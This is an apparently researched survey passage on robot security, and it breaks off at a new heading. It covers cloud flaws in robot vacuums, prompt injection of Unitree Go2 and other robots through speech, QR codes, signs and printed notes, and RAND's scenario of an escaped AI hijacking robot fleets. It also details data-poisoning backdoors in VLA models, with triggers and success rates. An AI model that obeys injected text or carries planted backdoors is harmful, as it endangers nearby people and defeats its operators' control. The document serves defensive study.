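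*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, who called this a failure to separate authentication (establishing who is asking) from authorisation (determining what they may do). Shark's cloud correctly identified a genuine Shark vacuum, but then let it command the others. DJI's servers had much the same flaw in how they handled Azdoufal's token. Stronger passwords or encryption would not have prevented either failure, because each man started with valid credentials for a robot he owned.

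Tokay0 contacted SharkNinja, the manufacturer, on 1 March 2026 and sent details ten days later. On 3 July the company said it would give him a completion date by 10 July. According to CyberInsider, he published on 13 July with the flaw still unfixed. SharkNinja fixed it on its servers on 20 July, a week after publication and 141 days after his first message. The company could have found the mistake without him, because Amazon offers an automated audit that checks for this kind of overly broad permission and rates it critical.

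### Ghost Robotics' Vision 60: losing control to someone nearby

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot. INCIBE published three high-severity flaws that Spanish researchers found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app, and Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises them. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Someone with a modified copy of the app could join a live session without the operator noticing.

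The third flaw lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), the robot cannot cryptographically check that its messages are authentic and unaltered. The flaw could also invalidate a safety assessment. An assessor may accept that a patrol robot sometimes misjudges its surroundings because a trained person is watching and can take over. An attacker who locks that person out removes this safeguard, even if the robot's behaviour has not changed.

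In the published descriptions, the attacker is close to the robot and connected to its own network. The descriptions give no estimate of how many robots are vulnerable. No public report describes an attack on a Vision 60 in service. INCIBE's advisory lists no fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still reported none in December 2026.

| Robot | Number within reach | Known to have been entered | Did anyone move it? | Fix |
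|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Unknown | A handful in US homes | Yes, strangers did | App flaw absent from version 3.0.0; this was not the reported cause |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | About 7,000 | A journalist's vacuum, in a demonstration | Only the engineer's own | On DJI's servers, February 2026 |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | 673,816 replied in one region | The researcher's own | Yes, the researcher's own | On Shark's cloud, 20 July 2026 |
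| Vision 60, 2026 | No estimate | None in service | No reported case in service | None reported |

### Whether learned behaviour played a part

In these four cases, the intruders and researchers gave commands through channels meant for the owner or manufacturer, and the robots carried them out. Nobody deceived a vacuum's navigation or exploited a gap in its training, and nothing published about the cases points to a learned model as a cause. A vacuum that followed fixed rules would have been just as vulnerable.

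The OECD's database of AI incidents includes the DJI case. Its entry, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), which has a machine-written summary, classifies the case as an AI incident because an AI system malfunctioned. But the malfunction described is the authentication flaw, which was on DJI's servers and was unrelated to how the vacuum perceives a room. Counts of AI incidents drawn from such databases will therefore include some conventional security failures.

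The failures recorded in the field so far are ordinary security failures. Three of the four cases involve vacuums, so they provide little evidence about robots that rely on learned policies for most of their behaviour. The record is also biased towards attacks that people notice. A family will report a vacuum that shouts at them, but the owner of a robot with subtly altered weights may see only a few more dropped cups. Still, the Ecovacs and Vision 60 cases show that an ordinary flaw can be enough to let an attacker control a robot's movements.

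### A database of robot flaws

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It collects published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. The security company VicOne helped build it, and CTFtime, a calendar of hacking competitions, lists researchers from VicOne's laboratory as organisers of the group's hacking village. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

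The group had assessed 1,134 records and found that attackers could exploit 897 of them (79.1 percent) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required physical contact with the hardware. Most of these records are not about robots, though. Just 255 are specific to them, and for that group the analysis gives the following figures:

- 167 (65.5 percent) allow an attack over a network without a login or any action by the user;
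- 127 (49.8 percent) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 percent for AI software;
- 81 (31.8 percent) could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's own judgement.

Some of the remaining 128 robot flaws may have been fixed. For example, Unitree has firmware that reportedly blocks UniBLEed, but nobody has independently confirmed the fix. When companies make repairs on their own servers, as DJI and Shark did, owners also have no new version number to check.

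A flaw normally enters the public record when somebody looks for it, reports it and allows publication. VicOne, one of the organisations that can assign CVE numbers, asks researchers for a detailed technical description and a proof of concept in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. A participant in the Open Robotics forum discussion *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* quotes the official description of the CVE list, which says that each entry has an identifier and a brief description but no technical detail or information on risk, impact or fixes. Database editors have to add that information themselves, so the figure of 81 depends on how the group assumed each robot would be used.

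By 2019, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues had already started a separate catalogue of robot vulnerabilities, described in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, because they found general vulnerability databases inadequate for robots.

The number of records in the database depends on how many flaws exist, what share of them people find, and what share of those they publish. The frequency of attacks is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of robots in service over a given period, and the database contains neither number. If twice as many researchers start examining vacuums, the number of records will rise even if no criminal attacks one.

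The number of CVEs assigned to a robot does not show how many machines are exposed or attacked. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* reported that the flaw had no CVE number when it became public, although it may have affected more than 600,000 robots. The Vision 60 has three CVE numbers and no reported attacks. Totals also depend on what each source counts. Before DEF CON 34, VicOne said that its laboratory had tracked "more than 20" public incidents and disclosures in AI-driven machines over 18 months. The database released later the same year has more than 50 times as many records, largely because it covers far more kinds of software. A combined risk calculation needs the yearly chance of an attack, which cannot be derived from either total.

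### AI agents that look for flaws

AI helped the person who found the flaw in the DJI case. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Unai Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues argued in a paper that robots used to be protected by the need for specialist knowledge, and that AI has removed that need. The paper has the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI*, as the earlier brief on the G1.

The paper's evidence comes from three consumer products: a Hookii robot lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. CAI, Alias Robotics' hacking software, started with only each product's name and looked for ways to break in. It reported 9 flaws in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The paper rates 30 of these 38 flaws as high or critical.

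They confirmed many of the flaws on working devices, but the most alarming consequences are inferred:

- **Mower.** The team found 267 connected mowers through the manufacturer's server and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. The paper does not describe them moving a customer's mower.
- **Exoskeleton.** Any Bluetooth device nearby could connect and send commands. A suspected error that might reverse the motors came from reading the code, and the team did not reproduce it.
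- **Window cleaner.** The team ran 16 commands without a login, including motor control. They did not test whether an attacker could switch off the suction and make the robot fall from a window.

The paper claims that anyone with such tools can now do in hours what used to take months. Its one direct comparison shows a much smaller gain, since a separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. The paper estimates that CAI was three to five times faster across the three robots, but describes the times as approximate and not controlled measurements. Security researchers also guided the assessments and stepped in when tests reached a manufacturer's cloud, so the study did not test whether a beginner could do the same. Azdoufal's case is better evidence on that point, though it is only one case and he found the fleet by accident.

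Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout applied a system built around Claude models to ten pieces of networking software used in industrial and medical equipment. The system made 362 initial findings. Testing confirmed 99, of which 66 were previously unknown. The system also rediscovered 33 of 82 known flaws, or 40 percent. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project. The models cost at most about $2,300 in total. This is strong evidence that AI makes the search for flaws cheaper, although people still spent considerable time building the system and none of the targets was a robot.

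Unconfirmed findings are a poor guide to danger. Finite State announced that its AI analysis of device firmware had flagged 802 possible flaws of one type, but its team demonstrated only 68 of them. Forescout's system also found memory errors more easily than errors of logic and design, and the overly broad permissions at DJI and Shark seem closer to logic and design errors. That limit may be temporary, since Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known logic bugs without hints in a test published in December 2026.

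Manufacturers can use the same tools before selling a robot. But finding flaws faster helps only if the manufacturer fixes them, and SharkNinja took more than four months to fix a flaw after a person had explained it. If AI multiplies the number of reports such a company receives, its repairs may fall further behind. Attackers with similar tools would then have more time to find the same flaws.

### RAND's scenario of many hijacked robots

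*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, considers what might happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI) took over large numbers of robots. It defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

The argument starts from the expectation that millions of capable robots will enter homes, streets and workplaces. Many will share software, so a single flaw or malicious update could reach them all. A hostile state, or an AI system that has escaped human control, could then give them harmful instructions, and AGI would let each robot carry out those instructions in its own surroundings. In the most detailed example, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the emergency services.

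The paper reports no experiment and no past attack of this kind. Its forecast of robot numbers combines market projections for mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, although these machines differ greatly in the damage they could do. The paper acknowledges that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. It also takes the view that robots' benefits will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly.

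The vacuum cases show that a single flaw can give an attacker access to a large fleet. Someone who spent one minute driving each of the 673,816 Shark vacuums that replied would need about 468 days without a break. A program could send all of them the same command at once, but "drive forward" would take one vacuum towards a staircase and another into a sofa. To do deliberate harm in thousands of different rooms, an attacker needs a system that can look at each room and decide what to do there, which current attackers lack.

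A capable learned policy could provide that, and some future robots would already have one installed. The policy would then increase the danger by working well, whereas safety tests look for failures. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a fleet. A developer could safely study one part of the attack in simulation by giving a policy the same harmful instruction in many different rooms and measuring how often it succeeds. An assessor could estimate the possible harm better by combining that success rate with the number of robots that one flaw exposes than by using either figure alone.

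## Unitree Go2: speech and printed codes taken as commands

At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 showed how it had made a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively by speaking near the robot's microphone and putting images in front of its camera. The AI model that chose the robot's actions followed what the team had said and shown. The team did not steal a password, change the firmware or take over the controller. It called the attack Kinetic Prompt Injection, meaning prompt injection that ends in physical movement.

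### BT6's experiments on the Go2

Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that BT6 ran the Go2 with versions 1.6 and 2.0 of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model that reasons about physical scenes. The robot's standard camera and microphone were the only inputs. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes the Go2 as equipped with ChatGPT, so an unmodified Go2 may react differently.

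In the sound experiment, BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the injected speech. The spoken phrases became part of the model's context, which it uses to choose actions, and the system could then select a more aggressive behaviour. In another demonstration, BT6 used a QR code to instruct the robot to find a person wearing shoes of a certain colour, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

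Antipov doesn't report the number of trials or any measurements from the three periods. He describes the robot attacking a person in his headline, but reports no contact or injury in the article. BT6's work is good evidence that speech and images can redirect a real Go2, but it doesn't establish how often such attempts succeed.

What the robot does after the speech ends matters because an injected instruction may outlast the moment when the robot receives it. In the model of Gong and colleagues, the planner works from the operator's instruction and all observations so far. A sentence that the microphone picked up five minutes ago is still among them unless the software has deleted it. BT6 sorted the failures into three classes, and the last of them has this kind of persistence:

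- An outside instruction makes the robot move against its original task or its safety requirements.
- Context created by the attacker replaces the operator as the source of commands.
- The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it took in earlier.

The last class may be the most dangerous because operators normally correct a robot by giving it another command. If a spoken "stop" goes to the same model, the model may follow the attacker's text instead. A stop button that bypasses the model avoids this problem.

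BT6 also examined the Go2's firmware and found a skill named "attack_people" and a separate command that switches off obstacle avoidance. It concluded that some combinations of assigned roles could disable object detection. Antipov doesn't explain what the "attack_people" skill makes the robot do, and the name alone is weak evidence. But an injected instruction can only trigger movements that the planner can request, so the list of available skills largely determines how much harm the instruction can do. BT6 did not need root access, because the Go2's planner could already make the robot run and jump. CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit* describes how DARKNAVY gained root access on a Unitree humanoid with a single spoken sentence.

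BT6 found that the same robot also had conventional flaws, which let an attacker forge messages during a wireless update, read location data without permission, and run code on the robot through the local network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The team also reported ways to bypass earlier patches and a way to affect the part of the storage used for a factory reset. Resetting a compromised Go2 might therefore restore the intruder's changes along with the original software.

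The two kinds of flaw could be more dangerous together than separately. Someone who assesses only the voice interface may tolerate an occasional strange instruction, because obstacle avoidance should keep the robot from running into people. If a network flaw switches obstacle avoidance off, an assessor looking only at the network may rate it as moderate, because the planner would still steer around people. Each assessment relies on a safeguard that the other flaw could defeat, so both would be wrong if an attacker used the flaws together. Antipov lists the findings separately and describes no test that combined them.

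### From typed requests to printed signs

Two years earlier, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania attacked the same model of robot with typed text. Their tool, RoboPAIR (2024), used AI to search automatically for wordings that would make a robot's language model comply with a harmful request. HotHardware's *Forget Unhinged Chatbots, It's Shockingly Easy To Jailbreak AI Robots* reports that RoboPAIR succeeded every time, within days, on a Go2, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and Dolphins, Nvidia's simulated self-driving system. Some models produced more than the researchers had asked for. One, told to look for weapons, described how to hit people with desks and chairs.

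RoboPAIR was a jailbreak, in which the attacker is the user and enters the text directly. Requiring a login would have stopped most such attackers. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) also notes that RoboPAIR's tests used samples of only five. Five successes in five attempts are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any true success rate above about 55 percent. The results showed that the models' refusals were weak, but did not firmly support a success rate of exactly 100 percent.

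CHAI (Command Hijacking against Embodied AI, 2025) let attackers command a robot without logging in, by putting text on signs in its surroundings. Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie led the work (UC Santa Cruz, *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots*, 2026). An algorithm first searched for effective words, then adjusted the sign's colour, size and position (The Decoder, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*). The second step mattered because the models often ignored plain signs.

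In a simulated emergency, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. With a sign on the crowded roof, it chose that roof in 68.1 percent of trials, and in 92 percent when the attack ran in a closed-loop flight simulator. Attacks on the driving model DriveLM succeeded in 81.8 percent of tests. In one case, DriveLM decided to turn left because of a sign, even though it had recognised the pedestrians crossing the road. CHAI's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026), also mentions a test on a real robotic vehicle but gives no success rate for it.

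An attacker may not need an optimised sign. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) printed 20 short notes in ordinary English and placed them one at a time on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. Some notes looked like basket labels, and others rewrote the sorting rule, contradicted the operator, or claimed to come from the operator or a safety system. They photographed each scene and asked three models what the arm should do, without moving the arm.

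Over 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 29.4 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.0 percent on GPT-4o and 5.0 percent on Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that claimed authority or forbade the correct basket worked on all three. All three models had successors by the time the study appeared, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Attacks succeeded more often when the operator gave a clearer order. On Gemini, the success rate rose from 21.3 percent when the operator just asked for a fruit in the blue basket to 41.2 percent when the operator spelled out the complete sorting rule. The rate also rose on the other two models. This may be because an explicit rule gives a note something to amend. Owners can't assume that more careful instructions will protect them.

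### Why a model cannot reliably separate descriptions from orders

Programmers can fix a command injection like the one in UniPwn because operating system commands have a formal syntax. The set-up program can pass a network name in a form that the system will never run as a command.

A language model has no equivalent syntax. Before each decision, the robot's software combines the operator's request, the microphone transcript and the camera image into a single input, and the model computes its answer from all of it. The software can label each part with its origin, and developers can train a model to give the operator's part more weight. But the model learns this weighting from examples, and nothing in the computation enforces it. Text from the surroundings can also imitate the labels.

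Better training would not entirely solve the problem, because wording often does not distinguish a description from an order. A robot should change its route if it reads "corridor closed" on a genuine notice, but not if a prankster put up an identical one. The camera records the same image in both cases, although the correct response depends on who put the notice up and whether they had the right to. The text on one of CHAI's signs, "Safe to land", was a false statement about the roof, not an order. Landing there would have been sensible if the statement had been true.

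Samarakoon and colleagues found evidence that the models had not simply misread the scene. In 99.9 percent of successful attacks, the model's written explanation referred to the note. The researchers call this "conscious" compliance, but that overstates the evidence, because they searched the explanations for keywords, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the models could evidently read the notes, and they treated them as commands even though the notes had no authority.

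Network access control cannot prevent this attack, which requires only the physical access any visitor has. Access control governs which programs may send messages, and the robot's camera is allowed to send images. Signing the images would not help either, because a picture of a forged notice would still have a valid signature.

### RIPA: text in view compared with forged sensor messages

Dorzhiev's RIPA study, published in June 2026, simulated a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, running ROS 2. It tested attackers who place text in the robot's surroundings and attackers who write to its middleware. The robot's software read text from objects and passed it to a language model, which chose one of two zones for the robot to drive to. An attack counted as successful if the robot headed for the attacker's zone.

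Dorzhiev tried three wordings on five models, running each combination 100 times. The first wording told the model to disregard its instructions, and the other two imitated the formatting that separates a system's messages from a user's. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Gemma-3n followed all three in every run. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B never followed the first but always followed the other two. These two models seem to have learned to resist certain phrases without learning who may give them instructions. Across all models and wordings, the attack succeeded in 83.5 percent of runs.

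To test speech, Dorzhiev converted the text to synthetic audio and transcribed it with a speech recogniser. For one wording, the transcription had a word error rate of about 92 percent, yet the attack still succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, and the other run timed out.

The attacker on the middleware used a program that published forged distance readings instead of words. The robot's own software converted the readings into a description of nearby obstacles, and the model made the robot turn or stop accordingly. This worked in all 90 runs. Dorzhiev considers the result unsurprising because the controller never compared the readings with any other source.

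| Route | What the attacker needs | Success on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Checked by RIPA's filter? | Blocked by authenticated middleware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on an object | A label in view of the camera | 99, 93 and 61 percent for the three wordings | Yes | No |
| Speech | To be within hearing | 100, 100 and 97 percent | Yes | No |
| Forged distance readings | Permission or ability to publish on the middleware | 100 percent for all three patterns | No | Yes, unless the attacker controls an authorised program |

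The percentages for the routes are not directly comparable, because the text and speech attacks sent the robot to the wrong place, while the forged readings made it turn or stop. The last two columns are more informative because they show that authenticated middleware and a text filter each leave open the route that the other covers. A developer who installs only one of them guards against only one kind of attacker.

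Anyone who can publish forged readings on an unprotected network could also send driving commands directly, as Dorzhiev acknowledges. Forged readings are harder to detect afterwards than direct commands. A monitor that compares each movement with the model's decision will detect no mismatch, and the logs will show a robot reacting sensibly to obstacles. An investigator could easily mistake the attack for a faulty sensor. Even stopping can cause harm if the robot blocks an exit or fails to deliver something urgent. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) cites work on attackers who keep a robot stopped or distracted with false but plausible warnings.

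RIPA also shows that small tests can easily mislead. DeepSeek appeared to follow one of the imitation wordings every time in a test of five runs, but the rate fell to 61 percent over 100 runs. About 15 of those 100 runs ended without an answer because the server was slow, and Dorzhiev counted them as failed attacks. Among the runs in which the model answered, it followed the wording roughly 72 percent of the time. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs, but repeating one sentence on a model set to give its most likely answer mostly repeats the same test. The study gives precise rates for only three sentences per model, out of the thousands an attacker could write.

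The same reservation applies to RIPA's filter, which checks incoming text against a list of suspicious patterns and sends doubtful cases to a second language model. It stopped all the known wordings and raised no false alarms on 20 ordinary commands, although 20 are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised wordings 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 attempts (10.2 percent) got through. All 58 came from two wordings; one worked in all 30 attempts and the other in 28. An attacker who found the first would succeed every time, so the average is of little use to a defender. The pattern list passed both wordings as clean, so the second model never examined them.

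Much of the filter's success came from a rule that blocks any message naming both zones. This works in a test where every legitimate command names only one zone. A real delivery robot will often receive requests to take something from one place to another, and the filter would block those too.

### Refusals and plan checkers

Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) reports that Robocurve, a US company that evaluates robot safety, tested whether advanced AI models would refuse dangerous tasks. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each controlled a pair of robot arms using images from three low-resolution cameras. There were five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a power strip in water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing two hazardous chemicals and pouring a drink that was really bleach. Each model was given each task 12 times under each of three viewing conditions, for a total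 of 900 trials.

With the original images, the models attempted the task in 27 percent of trials. They did so in about 88 percent when Robocurve blurred the images to imitate an unclear lens, and in 97 percent when it disguised the dangerous objects, for example by turning the doll into an apple. The last figure mainly shows that refusal depends on accurate images, since a model can hardly be expected to refuse to cut an apple. The result for blurred images is more worrying, because a dirty lens could produce the same effect without any attacker. Evidence that the model behaves well therefore depends partly on the camera feed being secure and the lens being clean.

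A plan checker separately reviews the model's plan before the motors carry it out. RoboGuard (2025) uses a second language model, isolated from the attacker's text, to turn general safety rules into specific constraints for the current scene, then checks the plan against them with formal logic. Attacks still succeeded 2.3 percent of the time, and at most 5.2 percent of the time when attackers adapted. These rates are low, but they apply to each attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts at the lower rate, or in 13 at the higher. Repeating the same sentence would probably not count as a new attempt, because the checker would tend to return the same result. Changing the poster every day could make the attempts more independent.

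Checkers that judge each step alone can miss danger that builds up across a plan. Researchers at Binghamton University designed PROTEA, another checker based on a language model, to consider each action together with the earlier ones. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* gives their example of a robot throwing away a cardboard box, which is harmless unless the robot put somebody's medication inside a few steps before. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate" at detecting harmful plans, a description too vague to use in a safety assessment.

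Even a perfect safety checker would let many injected instructions through, because putting a banana in the wrong basket or carrying a parcel to a thief breaks no safety rule. *AuthGuard-R* calls these attacks "safety-compliant mission hijacking", and its threat model assumes that an attacker may control the planner and everything it reads. To stop them, something outside the planner has to check whether an authorised person asked for the task, as well as whether the movements are safe.

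### Keeping instructions apart from observations

Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, calls eliminating prompt injection "a lost cause" and criticises developers who use filters and similar guardrails as their main security control. He recommends designing the surrounding system so that a successful injection can do little damage. His evidence comes from business software, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a robot that can run into people.

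Samarakoon and colleagues tested three modest defenses of this kind. Warning the model in advance to disregard printed text was 75 to 100 percent effective, depending on the model. If "effective" means the share of successful attacks prevented, 75 percent would reduce a success rate of 29 percent to about 7 percent. A two-stage verification was 85 to 100 percent effective, and masking all text in the image before the model received it was 100 percent effective. The researchers used the same 20 notes for these tests, so the figures don't show how the first two defenses would perform against notes written to defeat them.

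Masking comes closest to real separation, because the model cannot follow a note that it never receives. But a robot that can't read also can't find a room by its number or tell two medicine bottles apart. A developer could let through only the text that the task requires, in the expected form. If the software accepts a three-digit room number and discards everything else, an attacker can't insert an order but can still swap the door signs. Separation keeps the model from taking text as orders, but it does not make the remaining observations true. RIPA's forged distance readings contained no instruction, and they worked every time.

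The planner's permissions can also depend on the task. A Go2 following its owner through a park doesn't need to jump at anyone, and its planner should never be able to switch off obstacle avoidance. If the operator's authenticated request determines which skills are available, an injected instruction can only misuse those skills. This wouldn't have stopped the notes from misdirecting the fruit, but it would have blocked the instruction in BT6's QR code when the planner tried to trigger a jump. These limits work only if the software enforcing them is secure, and on the Go2 an intruder could bypass them through one of the conventional flaws.

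### Limits on speed and contact

A speed limit applies no matter what input misled the model or who supplied it. A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 15-kilogram robot, about the weight of a Go2, carries 67.5 joules at 3 metres per second. At half a metre per second, a sixth of that speed, it carries about 1.9 joules, a thirty-sixth of the energy. A slower robot also gives people more time to step aside and can stop in a shorter distance.

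Such a limit is only as secure as the part that enforces it. The Go2's firmware includes a command to disable obstacle avoidance, and a protection that software can switch off may fail during the attack it is needed for. A limit enforced in the motor drives, or in a small separate controller that accepts no changes over the network, would still work after prompt injection or the loss of the main computer.

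The studies of injected instructions measured whether the model followed them, not how hard the robot would have hit somebody. The benefit of these limits is therefore inferred from physics and has not yet been tested against such attacks. The limits also make robots less useful. A patrol robot restricted to half a metre per second cannot keep up with a person walking, and an arm that stops at the lightest touch cannot open a heavy door. A developer could lower the limits only when a person is near, but then they would depend on the sensors again.

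Many harmful acts require neither speed nor force. A robot could slowly and gently carry out four of the five dangerous tasks in Robocurve's test, all except the stabbing.

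## Poisoned training data: robot models with planted behaviour

An attacker can plant a backdoor in the weights of a robot's model by altering the examples the model learns from. Unlike prompt injection, this happens before the developer has finished training the model. Poisoned examples can affect every robot whose developer trains on them, whereas someone with root access can overwrite the weights on one robot.

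### How a robot learns from shared demonstrations

Most developers download a base VLA model that already links images, sentences and movements, rather than train one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples from their own robot and task. To create each example, called a demonstration or episode, an operator guides the robot through the task while software records the camera images, joint positions and movements, together with a sentence such as "put the brick on the square".

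The model learns to assign a high probability to the movement the operator made, given the same images and sentence. The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is close to zero when the probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls.

Recording demonstrations is slow, so developers share them, with no guarantee that a contributor is honest. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) examined what a dishonest contributor could do. At the time of the study, the community collection on LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning platform, contained 481 datasets and about 22,900 episodes.

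A poisoned episode pairs a trigger with a movement of the attacker's choice. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, write the resulting training objective as a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = −E_clean[log f_θ(a_c | x_c)] − E_poisoned[log f_θ(a_b | x_b)]

Here x is the input (images and instruction), a is the recorded movement, and f_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that movement. The first loss is small when the model copies the operator in normal episodes, and the second is small when it makes the attacker's movement in episodes that contain the trigger.

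The developer never has to add the second loss deliberately, because ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the episodes, including the poisoned ones. Each loss is weighted by its share of the data, so if 1 percent of the examples are poisoned, the second loss has a weight of only 0.01. That can be enough because the normal episodes never contain the trigger, so they provide no examples of what to do when it appears. The model can reduce both losses by copying the operator when the trigger is absent and the attacker when it is present, which is also why it can still perform well in normal use.

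### Three altered episodes among 320

Bühler and Schutera tested this on a real SO-101, a cheap robot arm popular with hobbyists, controlled by a small open VLA model called smolVLA. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick and place it on a black square. They recorded 400 episodes and kept 80 for evaluation. Starting from one shared model, they trained three versions on the other 320, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes.

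The researchers made the poisoned episodes from existing recordings, so an attacker would not need a robot to make them. Each episode had a trigger word in its instruction and a single fixed arm position in place of the operator's movements. The researchers tested each version 120 times, 30 with normal instructions and 90 with the trigger word at the start, middle or end of the sentence.

| Poisoned episodes added to 320 | Success with a normal instruction | Success with the trigger word |
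|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, or 0.9 percent of the data, the trigger word made the arm lock into the planted position. This happened wherever the word appeared in the sentence, although it had always come first in training. With one poisoned episode, the arm still moved roughly as it should but usually failed to finish the task. An owner would probably mistake this for poor calibration.

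In the first row of the table, the trigger word alone reduced the unpoisoned model's success from about 50 to 27.8 percent, presumably because the model had never seen such an instruction. The single poisoned episode in the second row therefore accounts only for the drop from 27.8 to 6.7 percent, or from 25 successes in 90 trials to 6, and not for the whole drop from 50. The result for three episodes is more convincing, because the arm adopted the exact position the attacker had planted.

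The experiment gives only limited evidence that poisoning left normal performance intact. About 15 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate between roughly 33 and 67 percent, so the trials could have missed a moderate loss. The experiment also covered only one task, one trigger word and one model, apparently with one training run for each number of poisoned episodes.

Bühler and Schutera conclude that developers should treat a dataset's origin as a primary security concern. Their results support this well for small fine-tuning sets, since one contributor could easily supply three episodes out of 323. The same proportion of the whole LeRobot collection would be about 230 episodes, and nobody knows whether the attack would work at that scale. An attacker might need far fewer. Bühler and Schutera cite work by Souly and colleagues in which 250 poisoned samples were enough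 for language models of very different sizes. If robot models behave similarly, an attacker would not need more poisoned episodes for a larger collection.

Developers who record all their own demonstrations could still inherit a backdoor from the base model. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reproduced the INFUSE attack, which plants a backdoor in parts of the model that later fine-tuning hardly changes. After fine-tuning on clean data, the model completed 92.6 to 98 percent of simulated tasks without the trigger and none with it. INFUSE requires the attacker to tamper with the model itself, so it shows the danger of an untrustworthy model file. Adding a few bad episodes to a base model's training data might not have such a lasting effect.

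### Triggers that nobody needs to say or show

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's starting position as the trigger, rather than a strange word in an instruction, which could arouse suspicion. A maintenance technician, for example, could activate it by leaving the joints at slightly unusual angles. The researchers poisoned 10 percent of the data for five tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg, and tested five models on a real SO-101 arm. Attack success rates ranged from 89.5 to 98.3 percent, and only one of the 25 combinations of model and task was below 90. Success rates without the trigger fell by at most 3.7 percentage points.

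Guo and colleagues count any task failure as a successful attack, which inflates these rates slightly. One of the poisoned models failed at picking and placing in 21.4 percent of trials even without the trigger, so an attack that did nothing would still have had a success rate of about 21 percent. They also describe 100 trials per task, which alone cannot produce a figure such as 98.3 percent, and do not explain how they averaged their results. Even so, the gap between normal and triggered behaviour is too large to result from these problems.

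The same tests suggest that simulation overstates how well attacks with visible triggers work. Two earlier attacks, which rely on objects in the camera's view, mostly had success rates above 80 percent in simulation but only 35.8 to 76.2 percent on the real arm. Changes in lighting and viewing angle can keep the model from detecting an object, whereas the joint sensors report a starting position fairly consistently. Guo and colleagues had an interest in showing that rival attacks were weaker, so an independent test would be useful.

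The SilentDrift attack, which Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, tested only in simulation, makes the failure itself hard to recognise. Many VLA models look at the scene once, then output a "chunk" of K movements that the robot carries out before the model looks again. If each movement is an offset from the last position, small errors δ_i add up:

E = δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_(K−1)

An error of 1 millimetre per step becomes 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50 steps, enough to miss a cup. SilentDrift adds the error gradually and only as the gripper approaches the object. A filter for sudden jerks would not detect it, and a person reviewing the demonstration would see a natural movement. With under 2 percent of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 93.2 percent and the clean success rate was 95.3 percent. Having the robot look at the scene more often would limit the drift but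 require more computation.

### Making a robot do something specific

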